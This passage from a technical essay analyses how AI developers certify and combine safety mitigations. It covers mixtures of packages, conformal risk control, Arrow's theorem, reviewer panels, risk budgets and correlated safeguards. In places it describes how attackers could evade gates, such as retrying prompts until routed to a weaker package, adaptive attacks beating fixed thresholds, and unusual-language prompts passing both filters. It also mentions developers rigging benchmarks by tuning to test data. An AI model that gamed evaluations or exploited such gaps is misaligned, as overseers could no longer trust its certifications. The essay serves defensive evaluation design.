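A developer can split its traffic between packages. If it sends half its requests to B and half to D, the average rates are 1.85 percent for misuse, 2.8 percent for leakage and 3.5 percent for wrongful refusals. This mixture meets all three limits, each by a wider margin than E does, even though B and D both fail on their own. It is the midpoint used earlier in the proof about weights. Sending any share between about 29 and 62 percent to B, and the rest to D, would also meet the limits.

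Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues note that a developer can mix packages that Pareto Testing has certified and keep the guarantee, because the mixture's rate is an average of the packages' rates and can't exceed the highest of them. B and D don't have that guarantee, so the developer would have to test a mixture of them directly.

Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study how to find such mixtures when several stakeholders each have a veto. They have deployment gates in mind, where a safety team, a compliance team and outside experts may all have to approve a release. Each stakeholder values each option between 0 and 1, and accepts a mixture if its average value reaches a personal minimum. In one of their examples, no single option satisfies everyone, but a mixture of 25 percent option 1, 60 percent option 2 and 15 percent option 3 does:

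| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

The developer doesn't know these numbers and can only ask whether a stakeholder would accept a given mixture. Choo and colleagues first ask about each option alone. They then ask about mixtures of an option the stakeholder accepts and one the stakeholder rejects, halving the range each time until they find where the answer changes. With m options, m − 1 of these turning points are enough to determine everything the stakeholder would accept. Finding each one to the nearest thousandth takes about ten questions, so five options would take about 45 questions per stakeholder, including the five initial ones.

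Their algorithm asks fewer questions by working out a stakeholder's full requirements only if that person rejects a proposed mixture. It then proposes a new mixture that satisfies all the requirements it has learned so far. If none exists, it reports that the stakeholders' demands are incompatible. With five packages, it can always trace the conflict to five stakeholders or fewer, so the developer knows whose requirements a new mitigation has to address.

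The method assumes that stakeholders judge a mixture by its average and that they answer honestly. A safety team that expects pressure to compromise might overstate its minimum, but the assumption about averages is more doubtful for a deployment gate.

Averages are reasonable for accidental harm. If each patient sends one urgent question and the service chooses a package at random, the expected number of wrongful refusals depends only on the average rate. But an attacker can keep trying. If a certain prompt always works on D and never on B, and the service chooses between them at random for every request, five attempts give the attacker a 97 percent chance of reaching D at least once.

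The mixture can then be weaker than either package. If no prompt works on both B and D, 3.7 percent of prompts will eventually succeed, compared with 1.5 percent on B alone and 2.2 percent on D alone. If every prompt that works on B also works on D, the figure is 2.2 percent. Both figures exceed the 2 percent limit, although the average rate per attempt is only 1.85 percent. Choo and colleagues suggest routing 90 percent of traffic to a high-performing but riskier model and 10 percent to a robust one, which would give an attacker a 90 percent chance of reaching the riskier model on the first attempt.

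The developer could assign each account permanently to one package, but attackers can open more accounts. Permanent assignment would also treat users unequally, since doctors assigned to B would have 4 percent of their urgent requests refused and doctors assigned to D only 3 percent, by chance alone. Random assignment gives everyone the same prospects beforehand, but that may not satisfy a doctor whose patient needed an answer.

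A sensible rule would be to use averages for accidental failures but require every package in the mixture to meet the limits on deliberate attacks. This would rule out mixing B and D, because each fails on one kind of attack and the mixture meets the limits only on average. Mixtures could still help a developer whose packages all resist attack but make different mistakes with legitimate requests.

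### When deployment differs from the test data

Learn then Test, Pareto Testing and MultiRisk all assume that deployment resembles the test. The first two treat test requests and future requests as independent draws from the same population. MultiRisk makes the weaker assumption that the test requests and the next request are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Attackers break both assumptions when they study a released model and invent new prompts. Developers can also break them by changing the model's instructions or tools.

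A small change to the prompt can push a model's error rate past the limit its threshold was set to meet. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a threshold that decides when a model should answer, with an error budget of 10 percent. When the prompt was changed to ask for step-by-step reasoning, the error rate rose to 20.3 percent. Recalibrating on that prompt brought it down to 6.7 percent. A change to formal wording kept the error rate within budget, at 7.8 percent.

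Fixed thresholds usually fail when conditions change more. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, in cases where the model's ordinary error rate was above the target. The thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Updating the threshold after each result helped when conditions changed gradually, reducing violations from 60 to 4 percent in one test, but it failed in the same 14 transfers. For models that use software tools, *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) found that violations increased with the size of the shift, and that new and adaptive attacks evaded a single fixed threshold.

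A developer who knows how deployment will differ from the test can relax the assumption by giving more weight to the test requests that will become more common. For example, if one kind of request makes up 1 percent of the test and 10 percent of deployment, each such test request counts ten times. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a guarantee for this approach, but warns that large weights may require larger samples. The method also can't give weight to an attack that is missing from the test.

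*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) recommends calibrating separately on ordinary data and on data chosen to imitate a likely shift, using the stricter of the two thresholds, and monitoring the model after release. A simple statistical test on the mix of a model's decisions detected 95 to 99 percent of cases where the mix of correct answers had changed. Monitors based on the inputs or the model's confidence missed that kind of change.

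Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, go furthest by dropping the exchangeability assumption altogether. In their example, a hospital's contract allows no more than 5 percent of its AI assistant's released answers to fail an automatic check of doses and guidelines. The model keeps learning from the hospital's data, so earlier test results don't describe the current model.

Their method treats evidence about each threshold as a bet. A score starts at 1 and changes with every answer that the threshold would release. If the bet is 0.5 and the limit is 5 percent, a pass multiplies the score by 1.025 and a failure multiplies it by 0.525. If the threshold is unsafe, the score tends not to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. The hospital can therefore check the score after every answer and certify the threshold once the score reaches 20. This takes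 122 passes if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 26 more. When several thresholds are tested, each needs a higher score. The assistant uses the most permissive certified threshold and withholds its answers if none is certified.

In tests that included 16 deliberately difficult patterns of change, this was the only one of ten methods that stayed within its bound and still released answers in every case. The bound is looser than the contract because it adds one allowance that shrinks as the hospital releases more answers, and another for how much the model and its users change between updates. A sudden attack could exceed the second allowance.

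The method also needs an automatic check on every answer, and its guarantee covers only failures that the check can detect. A program can compare a dose with a table, but nobody has an equally reliable check for whether a chemistry answer will help a poisoner. If one existed, the developer could use it as the filter. For misuse, a certificate from any of these methods is evidence about the attacks tested, so the developer should repeat the test after changing the prompt, adding a tool or learning of a new attack.

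## What the aggregation impossibility theorems rule out

A developer that can't say how many points of leakage would offset a point of misuse might instead compare the packages two at a time and prefer whichever is better on more criteria. This majority rule needs no weights or limits, and it seems to treat the criteria equally.

In the invented example, it selects A, the package with the worst misuse rate. A has less leakage and fewer wrongful refusals than any other package, so it beats each of them by two criteria to one. The full order is A, D, B, E, C, so E, the only package that meets every limit, comes fourth.

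Majority rule uses only the order of the packages on each criterion, which economists call ordinal information, not the distances between them. Package A, whose misuse rate is 4 percent, would still win every vote if that rate were 90 percent. The rule also depends on how the developer divides the criteria. If the developer split misuse into fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the packages came in the same order on all three, misuse would have three of the five votes, with leakage and refusals having one each, and the order would become B, E, C, D, A.

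### A cycle among packages that pass

Suppose the developer builds three more packages, all of which meet the limits of 2, 3 and 5 percent:

| Package | Misuse success | Privacy leakage | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| G | 1.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| H | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Package F beats G on misuse and refusals, G beats H on misuse and leakage, and H beats F on leakage and refusals. Majority rule therefore cannot pick a best package. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem for elections in 1785.

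If the developer compares G with H and then the winner with F, it will choose F. If it starts with F and H, it will choose G, and if it starts with F and G, it will choose H. Whoever sets the order of the comparisons can therefore pick the winner.

Giving the decision to one person does not prevent cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) reports that experimenters often found cycles in individuals' preferences when asking them to compare options in pairs. Kenneth May suggested in 1954 that this happened because people chose whichever option was better on more criteria.

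*Social Choice and Multicriterion Decision-Making* (Arrow and Raynaud, 1986) studies how to rank many industrial options on conflicting criteria. One response to a cycle is a "prudent" ranking, which keeps the largest majority it overrules as small as possible. This helps when some majorities are narrower than others, but every ranking of F, G and H overrules a majority of two to one, so the method can't choose between them.

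### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes well beyond majority rule. His theorem was about voters, but it also holds with criteria in their place. It covers any rule that takes the order of the packages on each criterion and produces an overall ranking. If there are at least three packages, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible pattern of results. Three packages have 13 possible orders, counting ties, so three criteria give 2,197 patterns.
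- Ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: a package that is better than another on every criterion ranks above it.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of two packages depends only on how each criterion orders those two. Results for E can't affect whether B ranks above D.
- Non-dictatorship: no single criterion settles every comparison in which the packages differ on it.

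Majority rule fails the ordering condition. A developer could rank packages by misuse and use the other criteria only to break ties. This would put B first, but it would make misuse a dictator. PROMETHEE, an outranking method that compares every pair of packages, violates the independence condition. A weighted sum uses how far apart the packages are on each criterion, as well as their order.

A group of criteria is decisive if, whenever they all rank one package above another, the rule does too, regardless of the other criteria. Weak Pareto makes the group of all the criteria decisive, and the proof then narrows this group to a single decisive criterion.

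1. Suppose a group prevails on one pair, so that the rule ranks x above y even though every criterion outside the group favours y. Add a package z that is worse than y on every criterion. The rule ranks x above y, and by weak Pareto it ranks y above z, so it must rank x above z. The criteria outside the group could order x and z in any way, so by independence the group is decisive for x over z. Repeating the argument extends this to every pair.
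2. Suppose misuse and leakage together are decisive, and apply the rule to F, G and H. Both criteria favour G over H, so G ranks above H. If F also ranks above H, misuse has prevailed against the other two criteria, and by step 1 it is decisive alone. If F does not rank above H, then G must rank above F, and leakage has prevailed alone.

Either way, one criterion is a dictator. The same argument splits any larger decisive group, starting with all the criteria, until one is left.

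The fairness proofs described earlier showed that no tool can meet certain requirements at the same time. Arrow's theorem limits how a developer can rank packages, not what a package can achieve.

### Why the theorem does not forbid gates

A pass-fail gate in effect ranks packages in two tiers, with all the passing ones tied above all the failing ones. This ranking violates two of Arrow's conditions.

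The gate violates Arrow's independence condition because its ranking of D and E depends on limits from outside the comparison. E passes and D fails. If both misuse rates fell by 0.3 points, to 1.6 percent for E and 1.9 percent for D, every criterion would still order the two packages as before, but both would pass and the gate would rank them equally. The limits act like an extra package with results of 2, 3 and 5 percent, and Arrow's condition doesn't allow the ranking of D and E to depend on how each compares with another package.

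The gate also violates weak Pareto. A package with 0.5 percent on every criterion is better than E on all of them, but the gate does not rank one above the other because both pass.

Neither failure is a good reason to abandon gates, because a gate tests whether a package is acceptable, which no ranking of packages against one another can do. But if F, G and H all pass, the developer still has to choose one. If the developer knows only how the three rank on each criterion, Arrow's theorem applies in full to that choice.

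### Scales that can be compared

Arrow deliberately left out the distances between ranked options because he thought adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. In 1970 Amartya Sen worked out how much more information a rule would need to escape the theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that measuring each person's utility numerically is not enough by itself.

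Suppose the developer can measure each risk but has no basis for comparing one risk with another. The developer may then choose any unit and zero point for each criterion's scale, so the ranking must not depend on those choices. On the original misuse scale, E and D are at 1.9 and 2.2. If the developer multiplies that scale by 25/3 and subtracts 14.3, they move to about 1.5 and 4.0, so the small gap between E and D now looks like the large one between B and A. A rule that considers two packages at a time and gives the same answer on both scales can't use the size of the gap. It can use only the order, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

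Rules that can compare different risks avoid Arrow's impossibility result. The table applies five rules to the original packages, dividing each risk by its limit where a rule needs a common scale. All five meet Arrow's conditions once those conditions allow rules to use the extra information.

| Rule (lower is better) | What the developer must be able to compare | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
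| Number of limits missed, with ties broken by misuse | whether each risk is above its limit | E, B, C, D, A |
| Largest ratio to a limit | levels of different risks | E, D, B and C tied, A |
| Sum of the ratios | sizes of changes in different risks | D, A, B, E, C |
| Median ratio | levels of different risks | A, D, B, C and E tied |
| Product of the three rates | proportional changes in different risks | A, D, B, E, C |

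Economists use a version of the first rule when they measure poverty by counting the people below a line. *A note on introducing a "zeroline" of welfare as an escape route* (2001) shows that such a fixed line is enough to escape Arrow's theorem, but calls the escape routes "limited". In the example, the rule treats D's miss of 0.2 points as no better than A's miss of 2 points.

The last rule is possible because a percentage has a natural zero, so the developer can't shift the scale as in Sen's argument. Changing the units doesn't affect the ranking. But a model that refused every request would get the best possible score, because its misuse rate would be zero.

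These five rules rank three different packages first, so escaping the theorem is a weak reason to choose a rule. The median ranks A first because it ignores the worst of A's three results, the one that matters most for a safety gate. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, points out that even when levels and differences are comparable, the feasible rules ignore many questions about how welfare is distributed. A developer might care, for instance, whether leaks affect many people or repeatedly affect a few.

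Dividing each risk by its limit sets exchange rates between risks without justifying them. To justify a comparison, the developer needs either a common unit of harm or an explicit exchange rate. A common unit might be expected deaths or financial losses, but harms as different as a delayed diagnosis and a published address are hard to express in either unit.

A much rougher exchange rate between harms can be enough to choose between two options. D has 1.8 points less misuse than A, but 1 point more leakage and 2 points more wrongful refusals. If a point of leakage is as bad as a point of wrongful refusals, D is better than A whenever a point of misuse is more than about 1.7 times as bad as either. Panel members can therefore agree to reject A even if their estimates of that ratio range from 2 to 50.

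Verbal ratings must also be comparable across risks. If a company rates both cyber and biological risk "high" and combines the ratings, "high" has to mean roughly the same amount of harm in each case. Otherwise, the ratings provide no more information for comparing the two risks than separate rankings would, and an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies again.

### Benchmarks as elections

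AI researchers face the same problem when they combine many test results into one ranking of models. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats the tasks in a benchmark as voters and the models as candidates. Some benchmarks rank models by win rate, which is how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. Adding another model to such a benchmark can change the order of the existing models, even if their scores stay the same.

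Zhang and Hardt tested eleven benchmarks of this kind. They ranked only the top fifth of the models, then searched for the weaker models whose addition would change that ranking most. In more than half of the benchmarks, at least one model moved by half the length of the ranking or more. These are worst cases, so a typical new model would change the ranking less.

They also studied seven benchmarks that average numerical scores. They simulated adding random errors to a task's answer key, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their order and so has much the same effect as reducing the task's weight. The more the tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more such changes could disturb the overall ranking, with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.61 for the win-rate benchmarks. A safety developer has the same difficulty, since it adds criteria to capture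 different risks. Ten versions of one misuse test would give a very stable ranking, but the developer would learn little more from them than from one version.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, study a case closer to a deployment gate, in which measures such as accuracy and speed are the voters. They used published results for 23 older language models on 57 subjects. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length of output, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. They found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but adding a model can still change the order of the others. In one subject, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5.

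Cycles were much less common when the team checked many combinations of models and measures than when it searched specifically for cycles. Majority rule gave a consistent ranking in about 94 percent of the combinations, compared with 67 percent for random rankings. The ranking was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but in 81 percent of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

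One reason is a pattern called single-peakedness. Packages fit this pattern if the developer can arrange them in a line so that each criterion has a best point and results get worse in both directions away from it. Majority rule then never produces a cycle, provided the number of criteria is odd. Packages made by tightening a single filter may well fit, because misuse is lowest at the strict end, refusals are lowest at the loose end, and leakage may be lowest somewhere between. The package with the lowest leakage would then win. F, G and H don't fit, because each is the worst of the three on a different criterion, so whichever one is in the middle is worse on some criterion than the packages on both sides of it.

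Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking for a consistent majority ranking first. If there is none, they look for a model that beats every other, and failing that, for the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On a separate collection of 80 datasets, 40 gave a consistent ranking and another 21 had a model that beat every other. This is a sensible way to make a shortlist, but majority rule can consistently favor a dangerous package, as it does with A.

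Treating benchmarks as elections also lets researchers study cheating. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) models training on a benchmark's own data as manipulation of the vote, with a cost for each task. The manipulator is a candidate's developer, who changes the votes, rather than a voter who misreports a preference, as in an ordinary election. A developer might similarly tune a package to a gate's known test requests.

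### Criteria are not people

Some of Arrow's conditions are attractive because they protect voters, and a leakage rate has no interests to protect. This weakens the case for non-dictatorship the most. It would be unjust for one citizen's preferences to settle every public decision, but a developer could reasonably decide that the risk of a biological attack outweighs any number of wrongful refusals. The people affected by the other criteria still matter, though. A patient whose urgent question goes unanswered could fairly complain about a rule that used the refusal rate only to break ties.

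The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to Arrow's unrestricted domain condition when it is applied to weighing moral values. A person might rank the same options in many ways, but a moral criterion gives only one fixed ranking. E's misuse rate is likewise fixed once the developer has measured it. But Arrow wanted a rule that could be set before anyone knew the preferences, and a developer that sets its rule before testing doesn't know the results either. The developer can rule out some patterns of results in advance, because a stricter filter will rarely reduce refusals, but probably not enough to exclude cycles among packages built in different ways.

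Independence is justified here because it stops developers from changing the result through their choice of which packages to include. Withdrawing E changed the result in this way under PROMETHEE. The justification from elections, that independence helps to prevent strategic voting, doesn't apply to test results.

Weak Pareto remains convincing as long as the criteria cover everything important. If they cover only misuse, leakage and refusals, one package could beat another on all three but make the model much harder to monitor, and the developer may then have good reason to prefer the other.

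The biggest difference between safety criteria and voters' preferences is that safety criteria are easier to compare. Arrow doubted that anyone could measure one person's satisfaction against another's, but a developer can estimate, however badly, the harm that leaks and attacks do to their victims. Arrow's theorem is therefore less of an obstacle for safety criteria than for voters, provided the developer is willing to compare those harms openly.

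### Panels of reviewers

Combining reviewers' judgements can fail even when each reviewer reasons perfectly. Suppose three reviewers assess a package and all accept the conjunctive rule, so each votes for release only if satisfied that the package meets every limit.

| Reviewer | Misuse limit met? | Leakage limit met? | Refusal limit met? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
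| 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

A majority finds each limit met, yet all three reviewers would block the release. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges. In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) call the general version the discursive dilemma. They give a parallel example of workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They also prove that other voting procedures that share certain features of majority voting have the same weakness.

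The panel can vote on each limit and let those results decide whether to release, or it can vote on the release directly. Under a conjunctive rule, voting on the release is never more lenient. If a majority votes to release, each member of that majority has found every limit met, so voting on each limit would also lead to release. But a panel that votes on the release may block a package without a majority agreeing that it breaks any particular limit, and the developer then doesn't know what to fix.

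The choice matters most for packages that are close to several limits. Suppose each reviewer separately runs the earlier 1,000-trial test on D and E. A normal approximation gives these chances of release:

| Procedure | D (breaks the misuse limit) | E (meets every limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each limit | 26% | 23% |
| Majority vote on release | 25% | 9% |
| Pool the three sets of results | 23% | 25% |

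Voting on the release hardly affects D but hurts E badly, because a reviewer votes no after just one unlucky result out of three. Pooling, the remedy given earlier for retesting, does better than either vote because it uses the measured rates, while a vote uses only whether each rate was above or below the limit.

Pooling won't help if the reviewers disagree about what counts as a leak or whether the attacks were realistic. The panel could then require more agreement on each limit. With three limits, if more than five-sixths of the reviewers find each one met, fewer than one-sixth reject any given limit. Fewer than half therefore reject at least one, so a majority must favour release. With m limits, the required share is more than 1 − 1/(2m), which is more than 95 percent for ten limits. On a panel of three, a single reviewer who finds a limit broken can block the release.

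## Dividing a total risk budget between criteria

A developer that is willing to compare harms can also start with the total harm it will accept and divide that total, called a risk budget, among the sources of harm. The US space industry went partway toward this when it replaced three separate launch limits with one total. Reliability engineers have the most experience with risk budgets, because they routinely divide a machine's allowed failures among its parts.

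In reliability allocation, engineers start from a target for the whole system and work out a target for each part. *MIL-HDBK-338B* (1998), a US military handbook on electronic reliability, gives the example of a truck that must run for an average of 1,000 hours between failures. The transmission's designers can't tell from that target alone how reliable the transmission has to be. If a part can't reach its target, engineers redesign the system or reassign the targets. If no assignment works, they have to renegotiate with the customer.

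Suppose a system works only if all n of its parts work. If the parts fail independently, their reliabilities multiply:

R = R_1 × R_2 × … × R_n.

Three parts that each work 99 percent of the time give a system that works 97.03 percent of the time and fails 2.97 percent of the time. Simply adding the three failure probabilities gives 3 percent, which is nearly the same. The sum is also safe to use when the failures are related, because of a rule called the union bound:

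P(at least one part fails) ≤ p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n.

The sum counts every system failure at least once, and more than once if several parts fail together, so it can't understate the chance of a system failure. A developer that keeps three risks below 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 percent therefore keeps the chance that at least one happens below 1 percent, however they are related. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) points out that every split with the same total gives the same bound. So the developer can choose the split on other grounds, such as cost.

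Li tested an equal split of the risk budget on AI systems that inspect network traffic in two steps, first naming the general kind of attack, then the specific variant. At each step the system lists possible labels, and it fails if the right one is missing. With a total budget of 10 percent, the average failure rate was 7.3 percent over 12 combinations of model and dataset, and only one exceeded the budget, at 10.6 percent. But dividing a budget correctly doesn't help if the estimates for the parts are wrong. When Li ran classifiers on traffic from a different dataset, a single step failed 100 percent of the time in all 12 tests.

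### Equal shares, ARINC and AGREE

The simplest division gives every part the same target. For n parts that must all work, each needs a reliability of

R_i = (R*)^(1/n),

where R* is the target for the system. The handbook's example is a communication system with a transmitter, a receiver and a coder. To reach 0.729 overall, each needs 0.9. For small risks, this amounts to dividing the permitted failure probability by n. The weakness is that equal targets may be trivial for one part and impossible for another.

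The ARINC method, named after the company Aeronautical Radio, Inc., divides the permitted failures in proportion to the present ones. If λ_i is the present failure rate of part i and λ* is the target for the system, the new target for part i is

λ_i* = λ* × λ_i / (λ_1 + λ_2 + … + λ_n).

Suppose a system's three parts fail 6, 3 and 1 times per 1,000 hours, and the system is allowed only 2 failures in that time. The parts account for 60, 30 and 10 percent of the failures, so their targets are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Every part has to cut its failures by 80 percent. This method assumes that an 80 percent cut is about equally feasible for every part, and it gives the largest allowance to the part with the worst record. If an AI developer divided its risk budget this way, a team that overstated its present risk would get a larger share.

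The AGREE method takes its name from a US Defense Department advisory group on electronic equipment. It considers how complex each part is and how much its failure matters. Reliability Analytics' *Reliability Allocation* derives the formula by giving each module an equal contribution to the system's reliability. It then sets a part's permitted contribution to system failure equal to the probability that the part fails and brings down the system. For small failure probabilities, the result is approximately

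λ_i* = n_i × (−ln R*) / (N × w_i × t_i),

where n_i is the number of modules in part i, N is the number in the whole system, t_i is the part's operating time, and w_i is the probability that the system fails if the part does.

A system with the same target of 2 failures per 1,000 hours might have three parts that run all the time and contain 5, 3 and 2 modules. If any part's failure always stops the system, the parts' targets are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. If the third part's failure stops the system only half the time, its target rises to 0.8. The targets then sum to 2.4, but the failures that stop the system still sum to 2. This is why PTC's *AGREE Allocation Method Calculations*, a help page for engineering software, warns that the allocated rates need not add up to the system's rate.

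For an AI developer, w_i would be the probability that a failed safeguard leads to harm. If only one in a hundred successful misuse attempts caused harm, the budget could allow a hundred times as many successful attempts as it could if they all caused harm.

Engineers designing something new may have no failure records to put into these formulas, so the handbook offers a method based on ratings. Engineers score each part from 1 to 10 on its intricacy, the immaturity of its technology, its operating time and the harshness of its environment. They multiply each part's four scores and divide the permitted failures in proportion to the results. In one example, a guidance system scores 10, 10, 5 and 5 and gets 284 of the 878 failures permitted per million hours, while the structure gets 73. An AI developer could already use this method, but the reliability of the shares would depend on the opinions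 behind the scores.

### Meeting the total at the least cost

None of these rules accounts for the cost of reducing each risk. Let C_i(r_i) be the cost of reducing risk i to r_i, and suppose the developer wants to minimize total cost while keeping r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n within a budget B.

If removing one more unit of risk 1 costs €5 and removing one more unit of risk 2 costs €2, the developer is wasting money. It could allow one more unit of risk 1, saving about €5, and remove one more unit of risk 2 for about €2, leaving the total risk unchanged. As it repeats this, the cost of the next unit normally falls for risk 1 and rises for risk 2. The savings stop when the two are equal, so at the least cost

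−C_1′(r_1) = −C_2′(r_2) = … = −C_n′(r_n).

Each side is a marginal cost, the cost of removing the next small unit of that risk. The condition covers only risks that the developer pays to reduce. If the first small reduction in a risk would cost more than the shared marginal cost, the developer does not reduce it.

In the example with failure rates of 6, 3 and 1, suppose that halving any part's rate takes the same effort, whatever the current rate. The effort per unit of reduction is then inversely proportional to the rate, so the easiest way to reach a total of 2 is to cut all three rates to about 0.67. This takes the equivalent of 5.9 halvings, while the ARINC targets take 7.0. If halving the first part's rate takes three times as much effort as halving either of the others, the easiest targets to reach are 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If halving takes equal effort for all parts but the system's target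 is only 4, the easiest plan is to leave the third part at 1 and cut the other two to 1.5. The handbook includes a similar algorithm, which raises the reliability of the least reliable parts to a common level and leaves the rest unchanged.

Interactions change the cost of removing risk. Suppose a filter removes one unit of misuse harm for €1 million but adds 0.6 units of harm from wrongful refusals. It removes only 0.4 units overall, so each unit of total harm removed costs €2.5 million. A mitigation that costs €2 million per unit and has no side effects is cheaper. In general, if a mitigation costs c per unit of its target risk removed and adds a units of other risks, the developer should compare

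c / (1 − a)

across mitigations and keep shifting effort until this figure is the same for all those in use. If a is above 1, the mitigation increases the total and has no place in the plan, however well it does on its own target. A helpful side effect makes a negative, so the mitigation is worth more than its target risk suggests.

A total risk budget can be met even when interactions between mitigations make two separate limits impossible to meet together. Suppose both risks start above their limits. One mitigation adds 0.5 units of the second risk for each unit of the first it removes, and the other adds 3 units of the first risk for each unit of the second it removes. No combination of the two brings both risks down to their limits, but the first mitigation still lowers the total by 0.5 units for each unit it removes.

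In practice, a developer often chooses among whole packages of mitigations, so there is no smooth marginal cost to equalise. It can choose the lowest-cost package whose total risk is within the budget.

### Adding up fractions of limits

Radiation protection and workplace chemistry both have a simple rule for exposures that share a budget. Divide each exposure by the limit that would apply if it were the only one, add the fractions, and require

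r_1/t_1 + r_2/t_2 + … + r_m/t_m ≤ 1.

A worker who breathes three solvents with similar effects, each at half its limit, is over-exposed even though each solvent is within its limit. Each limit represents the total tolerable harm, so each solvent uses half of the budget and the three together use 150% of it.

If each limit in the invented example represented the total tolerable harm, package E would pass every limit but use 0.95 + 0.97 + 0.98 = 2.90 times the budget. No other package would fit within the budget either, since the lowest total, D's, is 2.37. To bring E within budget, the developer would have to cut each of its rates by about two-thirds.

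If each limit were instead set at a third of the tolerable harm, the sum could go up to 3. E would then just pass, but so would A, at 2.53, even though its misuse rate is twice the limit. No package that breaks an individual limit can pass when the permitted sum is 1, but with a higher sum the rule becomes an ordinary weighted score and needs a separate veto to enforce the individual limits.

The same arithmetic can therefore be a reason to reject E or to approve it, depending on what the limits mean. The rule assumes that reaching any one limit does as much harm as reaching any other, that harm rises in proportion to the rate, and that the harms add up. Toxicologists often add up harms only for chemicals that damage the same organ or act in the same way. A substance may do no harm below a certain dose, and two substances can do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects, as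 asbestos and tobacco smoke do. AI failures can combine too, for example if a fraudster uses one prompt to extract a person's address and another to write a convincing letter to send there.

A developer can drop the first assumption by estimating the harm directly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year a service receives:

- 100,000 misuse attempts, with an average harm of €1,000 per success
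- 50,000 extraction attacks, with an average harm of €400 per leak
- 1,000,000 urgent or legitimate requests, with an average harm of €50 per wrongful refusal

One percentage point of misuse then costs €1 million a year, one point of leakage €0.2 million and one point of refusals €0.5 million.

| Package | Misuse (€m) | Leakage (€m) | Refusals (€m) | Total (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 4.70 |
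| B | 1.50 | 0.72 | 2.00 | 4.22 |
| C | 1.90 | 0.58 | 3.00 | 5.48 |
| D | 2.20 | 0.40 | 1.50 | 4.10 |
| E | 1.90 | 0.58 | 2.45 | 4.93 |

With a budget of €4.5 million, B and D pass and E fails. If the number of users doubles and they behave as before, every total doubles and nothing passes. Expected harms add up even if the failures are correlated, provided the developer counts each loss only once and includes any extra harm from combinations.

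Money is a poor measure of some of these harms. Ziosi and colleagues note that economic damage, deaths, loss of trust and violations of rights may not be comparable on any common scale, and that discrimination is hard to express even as a rough score. A developer could divide one risk budget among the harms it can compare and keep separate limits for the rest.

### Safeguards that fail together

Harm often requires several safeguards to fail, for instance a filter on requests and another on answers. If the safeguards fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply, so two that each miss 1 percent of attacks together let through only 0.01 percent.

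Safeguards seldom fail independently. Engineers describe a shared cause of failure, such as a flood that stops both a pump and its backup, as a common-cause failure. In the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each layer's failures comes from causes that disable all the layers at once, and the rest are independent. If each of two layers fails with probability p, both fail with probability of about

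βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p at 1 percent and β at one-tenth, this is 0.1 + 0.0081 percent, or about 0.11 percent, which is 11 times the figure for independent layers. Adding a third layer of the same kind lowers it only to 0.10 percent, because the shared causes defeat that layer too. Halving β would lower the two-layer figure to about 0.06 percent. A developer with two similar filters should therefore spend any further money on making them less alike.

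There is little direct evidence on β for AI safeguards. In Li's two-step systems, the correlation between failures averaged about 0.3. Li calculates that if two safeguards each failed 5 percent of the time with that correlation, they would fail together 1.67 percent of the time, compared with 0.25 percent if their failures were independent. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to a β of about 0.31. This is only an illustration, because Li's steps did different jobs and neither backed up the other.

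Li also tried using different language models for the two steps, but the failures remained about as correlated as before, apparently because some inputs were hard for every model. If that is true of misuse filters, buying the second filter from another company won't make the two filters' failures independent. A request in an obscure language or an unusual format could get past both.

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) also note that if several safety layers run on the same language model, one hallucination or malicious prompt could defeat them all. They suggest basing one layer on something other than a language model, such as a physical model of how a robot moves. They expect separate language models to help only partly, because these models share much of their training data and would all be examining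 the same plan.

In their design, each layer checks a different property and all three must hold, so correlation between failures lowers the overall risk. If failures tend to coincide, at least one layer fails less often, and the union bound overestimates the risk. Correlation is dangerous when layers back each other up. A developer has to know which arrangement it has before deciding whether it can safely assume independence.

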